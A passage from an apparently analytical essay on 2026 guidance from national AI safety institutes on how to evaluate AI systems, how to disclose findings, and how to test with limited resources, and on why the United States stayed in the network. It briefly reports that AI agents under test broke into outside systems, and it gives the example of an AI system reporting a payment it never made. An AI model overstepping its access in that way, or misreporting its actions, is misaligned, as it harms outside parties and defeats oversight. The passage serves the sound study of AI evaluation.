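The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) is about testing the finished product that people use. A model might invent a historical fact, while a customer service system built on the same model might invent a refund policy, pay the wrong refund or report a payment it never made. An evaluator therefore has to test the system with the filters, tools and memory it will have in use, in an environment where mistakes cannot affect real customers. The institute also named biased recommendations and data leaks as common risks, and advised anyone testing a hiring tool to know the relevant fairness laws.

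These are mostly present harms, including the bias that the UK institute had dropped. The Singaporean institute also addressed thresholds, which had disappeared from the network's joint texts. It advised evaluators to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system performs otherwise, and to keep fixing and retesting the system until those failures are gone. For less serious failures, it said evaluators could compare the system with an earlier version or with people doing the same job. A bank could use this advice to decide whether to launch a chatbot. The network's guide does not cover such decisions.

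Canada dealt with disclosure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose an evaluation's purpose, methods, settings, uncertainties and conflicts of interest by default. For sensitive material, it distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. An evaluator who found a reliable way around a model's safeguards could tell the developer how it worked and give the public only a general description.

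Canada also suggested that evaluators could securely send such findings to the network's members. This resembles the secure channel that Adan and colleagues recommended in 2024. Another suggestion was for members to keep some test questions private, so that developers could not train on them. Both proposals would give the network practical work on severe risks without requiring it to publish anything dangerous. There is no sign yet that the other members have adopted either.

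France's paper was about limited resources. According to AISI, the French institute recommended starting with light tests for signs of a problem that would justify a more expensive investigation, and stating in the report what the tests could not establish. Before testing, an evaluator would have asked which decision the work should inform, so that money would go first to tests that might change that decision.

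The Canadian paper mentions a fourth contribution, by the EU AI Office's safety unit, when discussing the risks or opportunities an evaluation is meant to examine. That contribution would be the natural place to answer the question about risk models, but AISI's summary of the Seoul meeting lists only the other three papers. The European paper may have come out later.

The United States seems to have taken up the question of report templates again. In August, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *NIST AI 200-2*, from people who use evaluation reports as well as those who conduct evaluations. If the network later adopts a template based on this draft, it will repeat the pattern of its first guide.

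AISI expected the members to give particular attention to agents next. As of October 2026, they do not appear to have published that guidance or changed their coordinator. They also do not seem to have responded jointly to the incidents that summer in which AI agents under test broke into outside systems. Their guide advises evaluators to isolate tests carefully and turn off internet access where a test does not need it, but the stated purpose is to prevent cheating. The members left guidance on containing agents to other documents.

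### Whether method kept the United States in

The sequence of events suggests that the turn to measurement helped bring the United States back into the network's joint work. In the summer of 2025 the United States stayed out of the network's joint test and its research agenda. That December it hosted the meeting that confirmed the turn to measurement, and its draft then became the main basis for the first guide. NIST said that Lutnick had told CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices and to help industry write voluntary standards. Guidance on method fits those instructions well. A joint paper on deepfakes and public trust, or on risks too severe for any developer to accept, would have been harder to defend to an administration that associated such work with censorship and regulation.

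The evidence is still circumstantial. The United States never left the network, and it sent a representative to Vancouver while the old name was in use. It must also have agreed to host the San Diego meeting before the members confirmed the new name there, though the others may already have promised to change it. NIST also gave political reasons for taking part, including promoting American values and resisting authoritarian influence. Those reasons might have kept the United States in the network even under the old name.

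The other members had good reasons to want the United States to take part. Most leading developers are American, and companies are more likely to accept a testing method that their own government helped write. Common methods would also make it easier for a small institute to rely on another country's results, which matters to members that lack the resources to test every model themselves.

The turn to evaluation method probably took little away from work on severe risks, because the network had done so little of it and the United Kingdom and the United States went on testing for such risks elsewhere. It took more away from work on present harms. The network does not appear to have followed up its agenda on synthetic content, and the research on bias that members considered in 2025 did not become a joint project.

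The network also lost its joint tests, as no new one has appeared since it turned to evaluation method. Nine members had tested agents for fraud without the United States, so they had the staff and experience to continue, but they may have needed time to write down what they had learned. The planned guidance on agents will make the question of harm harder to avoid, because evaluators have to decide which of an agent's actions are unsafe before they can score them.
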